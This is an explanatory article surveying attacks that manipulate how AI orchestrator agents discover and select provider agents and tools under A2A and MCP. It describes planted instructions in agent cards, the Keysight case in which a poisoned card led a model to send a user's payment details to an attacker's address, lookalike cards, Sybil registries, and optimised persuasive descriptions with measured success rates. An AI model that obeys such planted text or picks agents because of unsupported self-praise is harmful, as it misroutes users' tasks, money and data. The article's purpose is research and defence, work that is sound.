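# Manipulation of agent discovery and selection in agent-to-agent protocols

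## How one agent finds and chooses another

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and takes actions to reach a goal, such as searching, filling in forms and calling other software, until it finishes or fails. When a job needs skills or access that the agent lacks, it can pass part of the work to another agent, often one that a different company built and runs. The agent that receives the user's task and shares it out is the orchestrator, and the agents that offer it their services are provider agents. The orchestrator first has to find candidates (discovery) and then choose one (selection). It usually has little information about the providers beyond their own descriptions of themselves, and often no human reviews the choice. Selection manipulation is any deliberate act that makes an orchestrator choose an agent it would not choose if it had accurate information.

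The main open standard for dealings between agents is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published on 9 April 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies would get the full benefit of their agents only if the agents could work together. Until then, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), every pair of agents built on different frameworks needed its own integration code. On 23 June 2025 Google gave the specification to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and founded the new project there with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) named agent identity, security and reputation among the topics that still needed standards, and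 much of the later argument about manipulated selection concerns these topics.

IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0 of A2A, the first stable release, was frozen on 12 March 2026, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) listed cryptographically signed descriptions among its main improvements. On 17 August 2026 the project moved again, to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) described the aim as letting businesses mix agents from different suppliers without building custom connections. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reported that by November the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

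The foundation says that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that it is used in production in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. It also describes work by Google Cloud and PayPal on shopping agents that communicate with merchants' agents over A2A, with a separate protocol to authorise the payments. Because agents can be involved in payments like these, choosing the wrong one can cost someone money.

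### Booking a flight

Suppose a traveller tells her assistant to book a return flight from Lisbon to Oslo for under 300 euros. The assistant cannot issue tickets, so it acts as an orchestrator and looks for an agent that can.

An orchestrator first needs the addresses of provider agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists three sources for them. If the orchestrator already knows a provider's domain, it can request a file from that domain at a fixed location, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It can also query a registry, which is a directory of agents that can be searched for a service such as flight booking. Or a developer may have written the addresses into the orchestrator's configuration.

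The file it fetches from each candidate is the agent card. This is a short document in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, in which the provider states the agent's name, description, skills, address and login requirements. An invented card for a flight-booking agent might look like this, with notes on the right that are not part of the card:

```
{
  "name": "Example Flights",                 <- free text
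  "description": "Finds and books            <- free text
      scheduled flights in Europe.",
  "provider": { "organization":              <- free text (optional)
      "Example Flights Ltd", ... },
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [ ... ],               network address, transport
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
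  "skills": [ {
      "id": "book-flight",
      "name": "Book a flight",               <- free text
      "description": "Compares fares and     <- free text
          books the cheapest match.",
      "tags": ["flights", "booking"],        <- free text
      "examples": ["Lisbon to Oslo,          <- free text
          under 300 euros"]
  } ]
}
```

Version 1.0 defines 14 fields, eight of them required, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the same set. The invented card fills the eight required fields and adds `provider`. The remaining optional fields hold a link to documentation, an icon, the login methods, the rules for using them, and any signatures. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, a study of how to secure agent cards, mark four of the 14 as containing natural language that a model will read: `name`, `description`, `skills` and `provider`.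 The `skills` field carries the most meaning. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, tells developers that a routing agent reads this field when deciding whether to send them work, so the example requests are "closer to product copy than to documentation". This is sound advice for honest developers, but dishonest ones can also use it to decide which field to manipulate.

After retrieving the cards, the orchestrator copies their free-text fields into its language model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The context also contains the user's request and the orchestrator's own instructions. The model compares the descriptions and names a provider. A2A has no rule for choosing among agents, so whoever builds the orchestrator decides how to do it. The protocol does specify how a client chooses among a single agent's network interfaces, which is to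 take the first entry on the card's list that the client supports.

The orchestrator then logs in by one of the methods on the card, if the card names any, and sends the request with an operation called SendMessage. The provider either answers at once or opens a task with an identifier and a status, which the orchestrator can follow until the ticket comes back as an "artifact", the protocol's word for a finished output. The provider can pause the task to ask for more information or authorisation. The orchestrator never sees the provider's tools, memory or reasoning. A2A treats agents as opaque by design, partly so that rival companies can cooperate without exposing their internals. This means the orchestrator cannot check how the provider actually works before handing over the job, and has only the card to go on.

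### What the protocol leaves open

A2A prescribes no single way to find agents. *Agent Discovery in A2A*, the project's guide, recommends the fixed path for public agents, registries for companies and marketplaces, and direct configuration for agents that already know each other. The specification sets no standard interface for registries, so each directory's operator decides which agents to admit, what to check and how to order results. There is no settled method outside A2A either. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), surveys the mechanisms people are building but does not recommend one. It distinguishes between discovery before a task begins, when a developer can still vet the results, and discovery during a task, in response to an unforeseen need. Manipulation is a greater worry during a task because the orchestrator may be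 dealing with the provider for the first time.

A2A also has no test of whether a card is true. A client can check that the required fields are present and in the right format, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues find no binding guidance on how to judge a card beyond that. The specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but signing is optional, and a valid signature doesn't show that Example Flights really books the cheapest match. Software can check a card's format quickly, but someone has to use a booking agent to find out how good it is.

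### What an attacker wants

An attacker who wants the traveller's booking may have any of three goals, and a defence against one can be useless against the others.

An attacker may want his agent to be found, because the wording of its card has no effect unless the card reaches the list of candidates. In a registry, this means gaining admission and matching the searches that orchestrators run, so the agent's name, skills and tags are worth tuning. Where a developer has set the addresses by hand, an outsider has almost no way to get onto the list.

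An attacker may want his agent to be chosen from among those found. He can use the free text in its card to exaggerate what the agent can do or to address the model directly. He can also publish a lookalike card, which imitates a legitimate agent's card so that tasks meant for that agent go to his.

An attacker may want the orchestrator to trust his agent after selecting it. A travel booking task, for example, gives the provider the traveller's name, dates and budget. The provider can then pause the task and ask for a passport number or permission to pay. According to the specification, if agents pass credentials inside their messages, every agent in a chain may see them. The orchestrator also uses the provider's output in its later steps. An attacker with this aim may prefer a card that makes modest claims. In capability cloaking, an attacker publishes a harmless card for an agent that has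 further, hidden functions. Inspecting the card alone cannot reveal this with certainty.

How much an attacker can do depends on where he starts, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe two positions. The first is a malicious provider with no real business, who registers a domain and publishes a deceptive card from the first day. This is easy because domains are cheap, the path for the card is public, and he need not break into anything. The second attacker hijacks a legitimate provider's domain and replaces its honest card with his own. This takes more skill but gains him more, because he inherits whatever trust the victim had earned. An approved list that includes the victim now includes him, and any manual review done before the hijack checked the card he replaced.

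In both positions the attacker controls every free-text field and can write a card that passes all the format checks. The attacker does not need to see the orchestrator's instructions or to have dealt with it before. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues assume that the orchestrator is sound, so the danger arises when an unknown provider's text enters the model's context, before that provider has done any work.

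### Prompt injection, signatures and false identities

Three ideas from computer security recur throughout the subject.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. If someone plants a command in a web page, an email or an agent card, the model may obey it even though its operator meant the text only as material to read. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the command arrives through content that the system fetches from outside. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues distinguish explicit commands in agent cards from ranking manipulation, where the card only contains flattering claims, such as an unsupported accuracy figure or a boast of leading the industry. A filter that looks for commands will miss these claims, and they are hard to ban because honest providers advertise too.

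A provider signs a card by computing a signature from its contents with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. If a single character of the card changes, the check fails. A valid signature thus shows which key-holder signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. A fraudster can also sign his own card, so the signature does not show that the contents are true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card can still carry false claims about skills or instructions aimed at the orchestrator.

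In a Sybil attack, one party creates and controls many false identities. The attack works wherever a system relies on the number of identities and new ones are easy to create. The owner of a bad flight-booking agent could set up two hundred fake customers, have them hire his agent, and have each leave a positive review. He could also fill a registry with near-copies of his agent so that most search results lead to him. Signatures alone do not prevent this, since every false identity can have its own valid key. The attack becomes harder only when new identities are harder to create. The A2A card has no field for ratings, so any reputation score, a number computed from an agent's past dealings or reviews, has to come from a registry or some other outside system, and the attacker will target that system with his fake identities.

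### The same choice with tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced, connects an agent to tools such as a database, a payment service or a company's internal software. *MCP, A2A, and Where ACP Went* (martyn, 2026) explains that many systems combine MCP with A2A: the orchestrator hands out work to specialists over A2A, and the specialists call their own tools over MCP. An MCP server presents its tools with names, descriptions and a specification of the inputs they accept, and the model reads these to decide which tool to call. The tool's supplier writes that text, just as an agent's provider writes its card in A2A.

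Choosing an agent is similar enough to choosing a tool that experiments on tool choice count as evidence about agent choice, but there are differences. A badly chosen agent has more opportunity to do harm than a badly chosen tool, because an agent receives an open-ended request, decides how to meet it and can come back with questions, while a tool call only sends defined inputs to a defined function. An agent's card is also accompanied more often than a tool description by other information, such as a signature, a named organisation or a registry entry, which might help or mislead the orchestrator.

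### Four views of the weak point

Researchers and engineers agree that an orchestrator can end up with the wrong agent, but they disagree about the cause. Some blame the model that reads the cards. They argue that a system that lets sellers' text influence a language model will go wrong even if every agent has proved its identity, so they want to harden the model or screen the text. Others blame unproven identity. They argue that an orchestrator that cannot tell the airline from an impostor cannot choose reliably, however well it reads the cards, so agents should have to prove who they are. A third group blames the directories, which can currently list an agent without vouching for it, and wants registries to check agents before admitting them. A fourth argues that neither careful reading nor a verified name can reveal how an agent will behave, and that the orchestrator needs the agent's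 track record.

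## The view that the choosing model is the weak point

People who blame the choosing model start from the fact that proving a seller's identity does not change what the seller writes about itself. Even if every flight-booking agent the traveller's assistant finds belongs to a real company and has a validly signed card, the assistant still has to pick one by reading the companies' own descriptions.

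*Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) treats the router, meaning whatever part of a system assigns each task to an agent, as a privileged component because its decision determines which agent receives the user's request and which tools run. A router that selects agents by their descriptions has to process every candidate's description, including dishonest ones. Anyone who can register an agent can therefore put text into a highly trusted model's input without access to its weights or servers. The paper uses the term "router hijacking" for attacks in which instructions planted in an agent's description steer the router to that agent.

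### Instructions and persuasion

Planted commands and flattering claims call for different remedies. A planted command works only if the model mistakes material it is reading for its operator's orders, so a model that perfectly separated commands from data would be immune. A company could still persuade that model by describing its booking agent as Europe's best-loved, because the model is meant to use descriptions as evidence about agents.

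A listing can persuade with a claim that someone could check, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, with praise that nobody could check, or simply by being longer than its rivals. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) separates these three methods and sorts praise into superlatives, social proof (popularity with other developers), authority (the approval of experts) and promises about the outcome. Many demonstrations of bad selection do not separate the methods, so it is hard to say what they demonstrate.

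### Demonstrations with planted instructions

SpiderLabs, LevelBlue's security-testing team, gave an early demonstration in 2025 in *Agent In the Middle*. The tester assumes that he has already broken into one agent inside a company and wants to route the rest of the company's tasks through it. The company installed that agent itself, so an ownership check would find nothing odd.

He built four dummy agents on his own machine. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue, whose description included a claim that it did everything well and an instruction always to choose it. He then told a host model to use the most appropriate agent and asked it what one pound was worth in dollars.

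The model chose the rogue agent. In the reasoning printed in the post, it identified the currency converter as directly relevant and even as the most appropriate agent, then settled on the rogue for its supposed versatility and priority. Because the rogue's card combined a boast with a command, the test can't show which of them caused the choice, though the reasoning mentions both. The post reports only one query, to an unnamed model, although its title refers to an agent that wins all the tasks. The dummy agents gave fixed replies, so the further harm the tester describes, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate passed back to the user, remained hypothetical.

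Researchers from the Technion in Israel made broader claims that year in a talk at a security conference in Toronto, listed in Zenity's *Black Hat SecTor*. Cohen's abstract, in *One Agent to Rule Them All*, attributes the flaw to a design that copies text from an outsider's card into the instructions of the agent that delegates the work. According to the abstract, one malicious agent can then steal data, send phishing messages, stop the service and spread to other parts of the system, while everything looks normal to the user. The speakers also described a way to exploit a model's false statements and the user's trust in it to get users to install the malicious agent themselves, which would put it on the list of agents to choose from. The abstract gives no number of runs or success rate, so it doesn't show how likely any of these harms is. Alsheich and Peleg, who later measured router hijacking,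 were among the speakers, according to a notice for the recording, Peleg, Cohen and colleagues' *sector 2025 one agent to rule them all* (2026).

Keysight, which sells network-testing products, published a different kind of test in March 2026. The host agent in Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* had tools for fetching web pages, sending data to web addresses, running code and delegating tasks. It collected the cards of remote agents before any user had made a request, and one card's description contained malicious instructions. When a user requested a hotel and supplied a name, dates and payment card details, the model first sent all the booking details to an address the attacker controlled, then delegated the job to the hotel agent as normal.

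Strictly speaking, Keysight did not show selection manipulation, since the hotel agent would probably have been given the work anyway. The result may still worry orchestrator developers, because the card caused harm when the model read it, and the attack did not require the agent to be selected. The host put all its stored cards into the planning prompt, so a card for an unrelated service could in principle have the same effect, though Keysight did not report trying one. Keysight tested a single simulated scenario and included recordings of the network traffic, but did not give the model name, number of runs or success rate. It also sells a testing product that includes the attack, which gives it a reason to present the threat as serious.

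*Agent card poisoning*, a 2026 ICSCAN conference paper by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar, studied the subject in a controlled testbed. According to a summary by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the paper demonstrated that altered cards can redirect an orchestrator to an attacker's address and evaluated ways of detecting such cards. The summary includes no rates, so it is better evidence that the attack is possible than of how effective it is.

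### How often a router obeys

Alsheich and colleagues measured the missing rate for one common design. They assembled four honest agents and one malicious agent in AutoGen, an open framework for building multi-agent systems, and planted adversarial instructions in the malicious agent's description. They also replaced the agent behind that description with a dummy that failed every question. A router with accurate information would never choose the dummy, so any task it received must have been sent there because of the description or by chance.

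AutoGen's text-reading router chose the dummy for 75.3% of questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and 67.3% of those from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A random choice among five agents would have selected it 20% of the time. The margins of error were at most about 2.5 percentage points. The router's accuracy on MMLU was 12.3%, so the attack also made the system unreliable for its users.

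They then gave the same task to routers that do not choose by reading descriptions. EmbedLLM, which uses learned numerical representations of the agents, chose the dummy for 5.8% of MMLU questions and 0.9% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. The group's own router, ANTAP, chose it for 0.2% and 0.4%. The attack rarely succeeded when the choice did not depend on the descriptions, which is the most direct support for this view.

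The experiment was narrow, however. The tasks were test questions, the pool was small, and the agents ran in AutoGen rather than over A2A. The attack also used planted instructions, so the 75% figure is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve with flattery alone.

### The flight-booking experiment

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), a group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tested persuasion on agent cards directly in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*. They took the selection code from a sample system that combines A2A with MCP and changed it so that a language model chose an agent card from a list, given the user's request. They used another model to generate 106 requests for plane tickets and tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the choosers. The list contained a card for an air-ticketing agent and a near-duplicate with a different network address.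 They ran four trials.

| What differed between the two cards | Preferred card | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| One name was three times as long, with the same meaning | Shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description contained the same text three times over | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive and the other negative, at similar length | Positive description | About 98% |
| Both descriptions were similar in tone and length | More positive description | 84% |

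Padding an agent's name made it much less likely to be chosen, while padding its description made it more likely. The longer description was only the default text pasted three times, which added no information, so the trial doesn't show that models favor more detailed descriptions. The remaining tenth of the choices went to the orchestrator's own card and none to the rival ticketing agent, mostly when requests were vaguer, such as help with booking a family trip.

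The 98% figure is the most striking but the least relevant to a real market, because no company publishes a negative description of its own service. Real rivals all describe themselves favourably, so an attacker has to write a slightly more favourable description than theirs. The last trial tested this situation, so its 84% is the figure closest to real competition. GPT-4o's choices became somewhat arbitrary in that trial, and a planning agent that was also on the list took some of the requests. Even so, a difference in tone that carried no information about quality sent most of the requests to the agent with the more favourable description.

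The published percentages are consistent with running each of the 106 requests once through each of the two models, for 212 choices (205 of 212 is 96.7%). If so, ordinary sampling error would put the true value of the 84% rate somewhere between 79% and 89%. But all the requests in a trial tested the same pair of descriptions. A different pair, equally close in tone, might have produced a quite different rate, and testing more flight requests would not reveal this.

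Qiao and colleagues also do not mention shuffling the cards. If the winning card always came first, its position might explain some or all of its lead. In the trial on names, the models preferred the original card, while in the trial on repeated descriptions they preferred the altered duplicate. If the duplicate was in the same place both times, position alone cannot explain both results, though it could still have inflated the 84%.

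Another problem is that the paper's models were outdated when it appeared in October 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and their makers had replaced both several times by then.

People who put identity first also object that the duplicate was in effect a lookalike card, and that an orchestrator able to verify the original might have had grounds to prefer it. The experiment doesn't show that persuasion works between two sellers who are both open about their identities.

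### Praise, order and newer models

Wang's experiment addresses most of these problems, although it concerns tools rather than agents. In each trial, a model received one request and two tool listings and had to call one of the tools. Wang built the listings from blocks so that they differed only in the element being tested, used neutral filler to even out their length, and ran every trial with the listings in both orders. The main study used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

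A listing that combined all four kinds of praise gained 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. Superlatives alone added 31 and 39 points. A verifiable specification did about as well as one superlative, so the models did not favor claims that a buyer could hold a seller to. When Wang tested a few held-out subject areas at the end, combined praise still added 35 and 31 points, but no single kind of praise had a statistically reliable effect there. Wang calls the results provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise phrases contain no factual claims.

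Order mattered even more. With two identical listings, both models chose the first one about 72 percentage points more often than the second. An earlier, looser study by Wang covered five models, and four of them shared this preference. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. An experiment that doesn't control for order can therefore overstate or understate the effect of wording, depending on the model, and this caveat applies to the UCLA figures.

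The tools so far have been equally good, so the user loses little if self-praise decides between them. The user is harmed when the tool chosen for its self-praise is worse. Wang tested this with tools that could not do the job. When a tool lacked the required region or language, neither of the two main models ever chose it, however strong its self-praise. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, self-praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst on file handling, where the request and the limits were in different units. It chose the incapable tool in half the trials without self-praise and in 80% with it.

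For the traveller, this suggests that an agent that doesn't serve Oslo will not get her booking by calling itself world-class, though an agent with an inconvenient figure in its description might. Planted instructions can work even for an agent that can't do the task. The dummy in the AutoGen test could do nothing and was still chosen most of the time.

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) describes an experiment with *skills*, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads when it needs them for a job. Agents chose between an original skill and a copy with an altered description. They chose the altered version 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Every model tested favoured the altered version, and all four styles of manipulation worked. Qwen-3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, was among the models with average rates above 80%, so size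 by itself does not seem to protect a model. None of this repeats the UCLA test with agent cards and current models, but the results point in the same direction across three kinds of listing. Later researchers have asked how much more a seller can gain by optimising the wording automatically.

Wang also explains why persuasion would spread even without criminals. Let κ be the factor by which praise multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen. Two equal, plainly described tools each get half the traffic. If one adds praise, its share rises from 1/2 to κ/(κ+1). If its rival's description already contains praise, adding praise raises its share from 1/(κ+1) back to 1/2. In both cases the gain is (κ−1)/(κ+1) times the fair half-share.

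Wang estimates κ at about 23 for nano and 10 for mini. At these values, adding praise to a description is profitable unless it costs more than 0.92 (nano) or 0.82 (mini) of a provider's fair share of traffic, and a few adjectives cost almost nothing. At first, an honest provider that keeps its description sober loses business. Once every provider adds praise, their shares return to one half, and each still bears the cost of the praise.

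### Hardening the model or removing the text

If the model is the weak point, the obvious remedy is to make it harder to influence, and prompts can help considerably against planted instructions. In another part of their paper, Qiao and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command, with 50 runs for each condition. Without protection, commands to change the agent's behaviour succeeded in 90% of runs and commands to adopt a new role in 98%. Telling the agent what it must not do did not help (100% and 94%), but also giving it a specific step to carry out in response cut the rates to 4% and 0%. A general warning to expect attacks left both at 64%. The test used a web page rather than an agent card, but in both cases the model can mistake text it reads for instructions.

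This treatment works less well against persuasion. In Wang's five-model study, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices by 12 points and had almost no effect on the other four models. A "Sponsored" label worked better, lowering the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in every model except DeepSeek-V3. However, a deceptive seller won't label its own tool, so someone else has to.

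The alternative is to show the model less of the seller's text. Some proposals would screen out suspicious cards before the model chooses. Wang proposes that registries list abilities and limits in separate fields and withhold the sales text from the model. For tools with numeric limits, this raised the nano model's correct choices from 49% to 88%. About two thirds of the gain came from the separate fields and the rest from removing the sales text. For the mini model, only removing the sales text helped.

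This looks like the best-supported remedy for honest exaggeration. It does much less against lying, because a fraudster can enter a false number in a field as easily as in a sentence. Wang notes that registries would have to verify the fields, but did not test how they could do so. The critics of the view are right that even a model unswayed by a card's wording could not determine whether the card was true.

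ANTAP removes self-description altogether. When an agent registers, the platform gives it a set of test questions, 1,000 in the main experiments. It records +1 for each correct answer without unauthorised use of a tool and −1 otherwise. These marks form a matrix Y, with one row for each agent. An encoder turns the questions into numerical vectors, which form the rows of a matrix Q. The platform then computes

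W* = Y(QQᵀ + λI)⁻¹Q

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the fit stable. Each row of W* summarises the kinds of question on which one agent tends to succeed. For a new request with vector z, the router calculates W*z and sends the request to the agent with the highest score. The agent's description does not appear anywhere in the calculation, so no wording in it can change the result.

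This approach requires someone to test every agent before it can receive work, under conditions that the agent's owner cannot tamper with. Exam questions have answer keys, but a test set for booking agents would need simulated airlines or real tickets, and someone would have to judge whether each fare was the cheapest. An assistant that meets a new provider halfway through arranging a trip has no scores for it, so it must either wait for the tests or rely on the provider's card.

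## How far an optimised description can shift the choice

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly wrote a listing by hand and tried it once. A seller who wants business would keep rewriting the listing until it brought in orders. Four groups have automated this rewriting and measured how much it helps. All four studied tools rather than agents, which makes the test cleaner because the attacker controls only a name and a description, and software can count the model's tool calls.

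### The aim and the search

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, write the attacker's aim as a formula. In slightly simplified notation it is

t* = arg max Σ P( call(t) | s ∘ def(T ∪ {t}) ∘ q )

where the sum runs over every request q in a set Q of requests that users are likely to make. The letter t stands for the two texts the attacker may write, a name and a description. T is the set of competing tools, and T ∪ {t} is that set with the attacker's tool added. The function def turns the set into the text that the model reads, s is the operator's instructions, and ∘ means joining texts end to end. Everything to the right of the bar is therefore what the model has in front of it. Call(t) is the output with which the model calls the attacker's tool, and P is the probability of that output. Arg max picks the t that makes the sum largest, and t* is the result.

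The formula does not measure whether the tool works. It sums over the many ways travellers ask for a flight, so a description must get the tool chosen across these requests, and one tuned to a single request scores badly.

ToolTweak searches for an effective tool name and description because no one can calculate the best ones directly. A language model proposes a version, and the attacker counts how often the target model calls the tool over 100 requests. The attacker then gives the first model the score, its earlier attempts and the rivals' listings, and asks for another version. After ten rounds the attacker keeps the best version, though most of the gain comes in the first two. Sneh and colleagues compare this to A/B testing by ordinary companies. Their attacker is a legitimate seller on a marketplace who receives usage statistics and a sample of users' requests.

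### Reading a selection rate

Suppose five flight-booking tools work equally well and a model splits 1,000 user requests evenly among them, so each gets 200. If one seller rewrites its listing and the model then picks its tool 60% of the time, that tool gets 600 requests, triple its earlier share. If the other four split the remaining 400 evenly, each drops to 100, even though their sellers changed nothing.

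With only one rival, the fair share would be 50%, so the same 60% would increase the attacker's traffic by only a fifth. The odds multiplier κ from *Advertising to Agents* helps compare experiments with different numbers of rivals. For a share s and n equal rivals, κ = n·s/(1 − s), so a 60% share gives a κ of 6 against four rivals and 1.5 against one.

Only rivals that can do the job count towards n. Adding fifteen irrelevant tools to the list makes the test look harder but does not change the fair share.

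### Optimised wording and plain boasting

Sneh and colleagues took ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and address lookup, with five real services for each. They attacked each of the 50 listings in turn and shuffled the order of the tools, which removes the position effect that confounds the UCLA figures. For comparison, they tried a fixed suffix of a few hand-written sentences that say the tool is popular and endorsed and instruct the model to use it. The table gives the average percentage of requests that went to the attacked tool. The last two columns show the results when the model first rewrote every description in neutral language.

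| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed suffix | ToolTweak after rewriting | Fixed suffix after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20 | 82 | 69 | 49 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19 | 74 | 76 | 63 | 38 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20 | 51 | 89 | 33 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19 | 49 | 56 | 30 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 46 | 61 | 34 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 34 | 38 | 27 | 20 |

The ToolTweak column corresponds to a κ of roughly 18 for DeepSeek but only 2 for Llama. The column slightly overstates the attack's effect, because each figure is the best of ten scores. An attacker who changed nothing and kept the best of ten could expect up to about 26% by luck. Most of the gains are far too large for luck to explain, but it could account for part of Llama's rise to 34%.

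More surprisingly, the fixed suffix, a few sentences that anyone could copy, beat ten rounds of ToolTweak's optimisation on five of the six models. When the model rewrote the descriptions first, the suffix lost most of its effect and ToolTweak beat it on every model, though barely on Qwen. When the attacker optimised against a model that was already rewriting descriptions, ToolTweak recovered all of the effect it had lost to rewriting on Llama and Qwen, and part of it on the other four models.

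One reason may be that the rewriting did not change the tools' names. In a side test, Sneh and colleagues found very different selection rates for two tools that were identical except that one name ended in 1 and the other in 2. Another reason may be that ToolTweak's bias is in claims that sound factual, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep.

The same trade-off appears in MCP. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what they call the MCP preference manipulation attack by setting one manipulated server against five equivalent ones. The tests covered eight kinds of service and five models, with ten requests for each service. With a one-sentence superlative at the start of its description, the manipulated server won 100% of requests in almost every setting, compared with 16.7% if all six servers were chosen equally often. Such a sentence is easy to spot, so the researchers also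 had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions in four advertising styles and then evolve variants over five rounds. This search kept the variants that looked least suspicious, without checking whether the model chose the tool.

With the subtler descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the manipulated server for 92% of requests on average, DeepSeek-V3 for 79%, Qwen3-235B for 74% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 63%. Descriptions that implied expert endorsement worked best, at 95% or more on those four models. GPT-4o chose the manipulated server only 22% of the time, and Wang and colleagues speculate that it has some special defence.

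That explanation looks doubtful. With the exaggerated style, GPT-4o chose the manipulated tool in 0% of cases for six kinds of service, 10% for weather and 100% for web search. All ten requests for a service share one set of descriptions, so each figure is closer to one observation than to ten. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) repeated the attack on four of the services with freshly generated descriptions, and GPT-4o chose the manipulated tool in 90%, 0%, 60% and 100% of cases. The average is 62.5%, against 25% in the original figures used for comparison. The fair share of 16.7% also assumes that models choose equally among identical listings, which they do not.

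A further test by Wang and colleagues complicates the prediction in *Advertising to Agents* that praise remains effective even when everyone uses it. They offered models eight servers that tell the time, six with manipulated listings and two with plain ones. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose a plain one every time, and their explanations cited a preference for the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulated ones. The test covered only one kind of service, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that plain listings can stand out when most others are manipulated.

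Wang and colleagues also estimate that the blunt version of the attack could divert about $248,000 a year among the leading web-search servers. This figure is a rough order of magnitude at best, because it depends on guesses about how many users pay and how many competing servers they install, and the market total behind it includes only four of the five servers listed.

### Getting onto the shortlist

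A model can read five or twenty listings at once, but a large directory holds thousands. Accuracy drops well before that point. In a test by Dai and colleagues, correct choices without any attack fell from 82% with ten tools to 62.5% with forty. Systems with large collections therefore choose in two steps, and an attacker has to succeed at both.

In the first step, retrieval, an encoder (a model that turns text into a list of numbers) converts the request and every tool description into vectors. The system compares these vectors, for instance by the angle between them, and keeps the k tools closest to the request. In the second step, the language model reads those k listings and picks one. Retrieval favours text that resembles the request, so a boast about quality does little to help a listing reach the shortlist. The shortlisted tools are already relevant, so relevance alone no longer sets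 a listing apart when the model chooses.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack built around this difference. It splits the description into two parts and optimises each for one step. For retrieval, a language model reads a handful of sample requests and describes a tool that would answer them all, which places the text close to such requests. For the choice, another model proposes variants of the second part, tests them and develops new variants from the most successful. A second version of the attack adjusts individual words using gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change a model's output.

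The attacker in this design can't query the target or see its library, retriever, model or shortlist length. Instead, he builds a stand-in with five invented requests, four invented competitors for each, and a freely available model to make the choice. He hopes that what works on the stand-in will also work on the target.

With GPT-4o as the target, the gradient-free version of the attack succeeded on 96% of requests in a library of 199 tools and 85% in one of 9,650. In the larger library, a single planted listing reached the top five 95% of the time. Across eight models, the success rate ranged from 83% to nearly 100% in the small library and from 78% to 93% in the large one.

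Shi and colleagues also tested each half of the description alone, on one task with GPT-4o. With only the retrieval half, the tool always reached the shortlist, but the model chose it just 5% of the time. This is the study's closest figure to a baseline, since it shows how often the model chose a relevant tool over genuine competitors without the persuasive passage. With only the persuasive half, the tool reached the shortlist in 65% of cases and was chosen in 63%, so the model almost always picked it once it was shortlisted. With both halves, the model chose the tool 99% of the time. Five hand-written injection attacks had success rates between 0.4% and 32% in the small library. Shi and colleagues attribute these lower rates mainly to retrieval, because text that consists of commands rarely resembles a request.

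All eight models are from before 2025, so these rates are outdated. The account of the two steps is more current, because systems with large libraries still work this way.

### Models the attacker has never tested

An attacker usually doesn't know which model will read the listing, and that model may change. How well a description works on unfamiliar models therefore matters more than its score on the model used to optimise it.

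In ToolTweak, the effect of an optimised description depended more on the target model's susceptibility than on the attacking model's skill. DeepSeek chose the attacked tool about 60% of the time whichever model had written the description. Gemini and Llama mostly chose it between 20% and 40% of the time when another model had written the description, and the lower end of that range is no better than chance.

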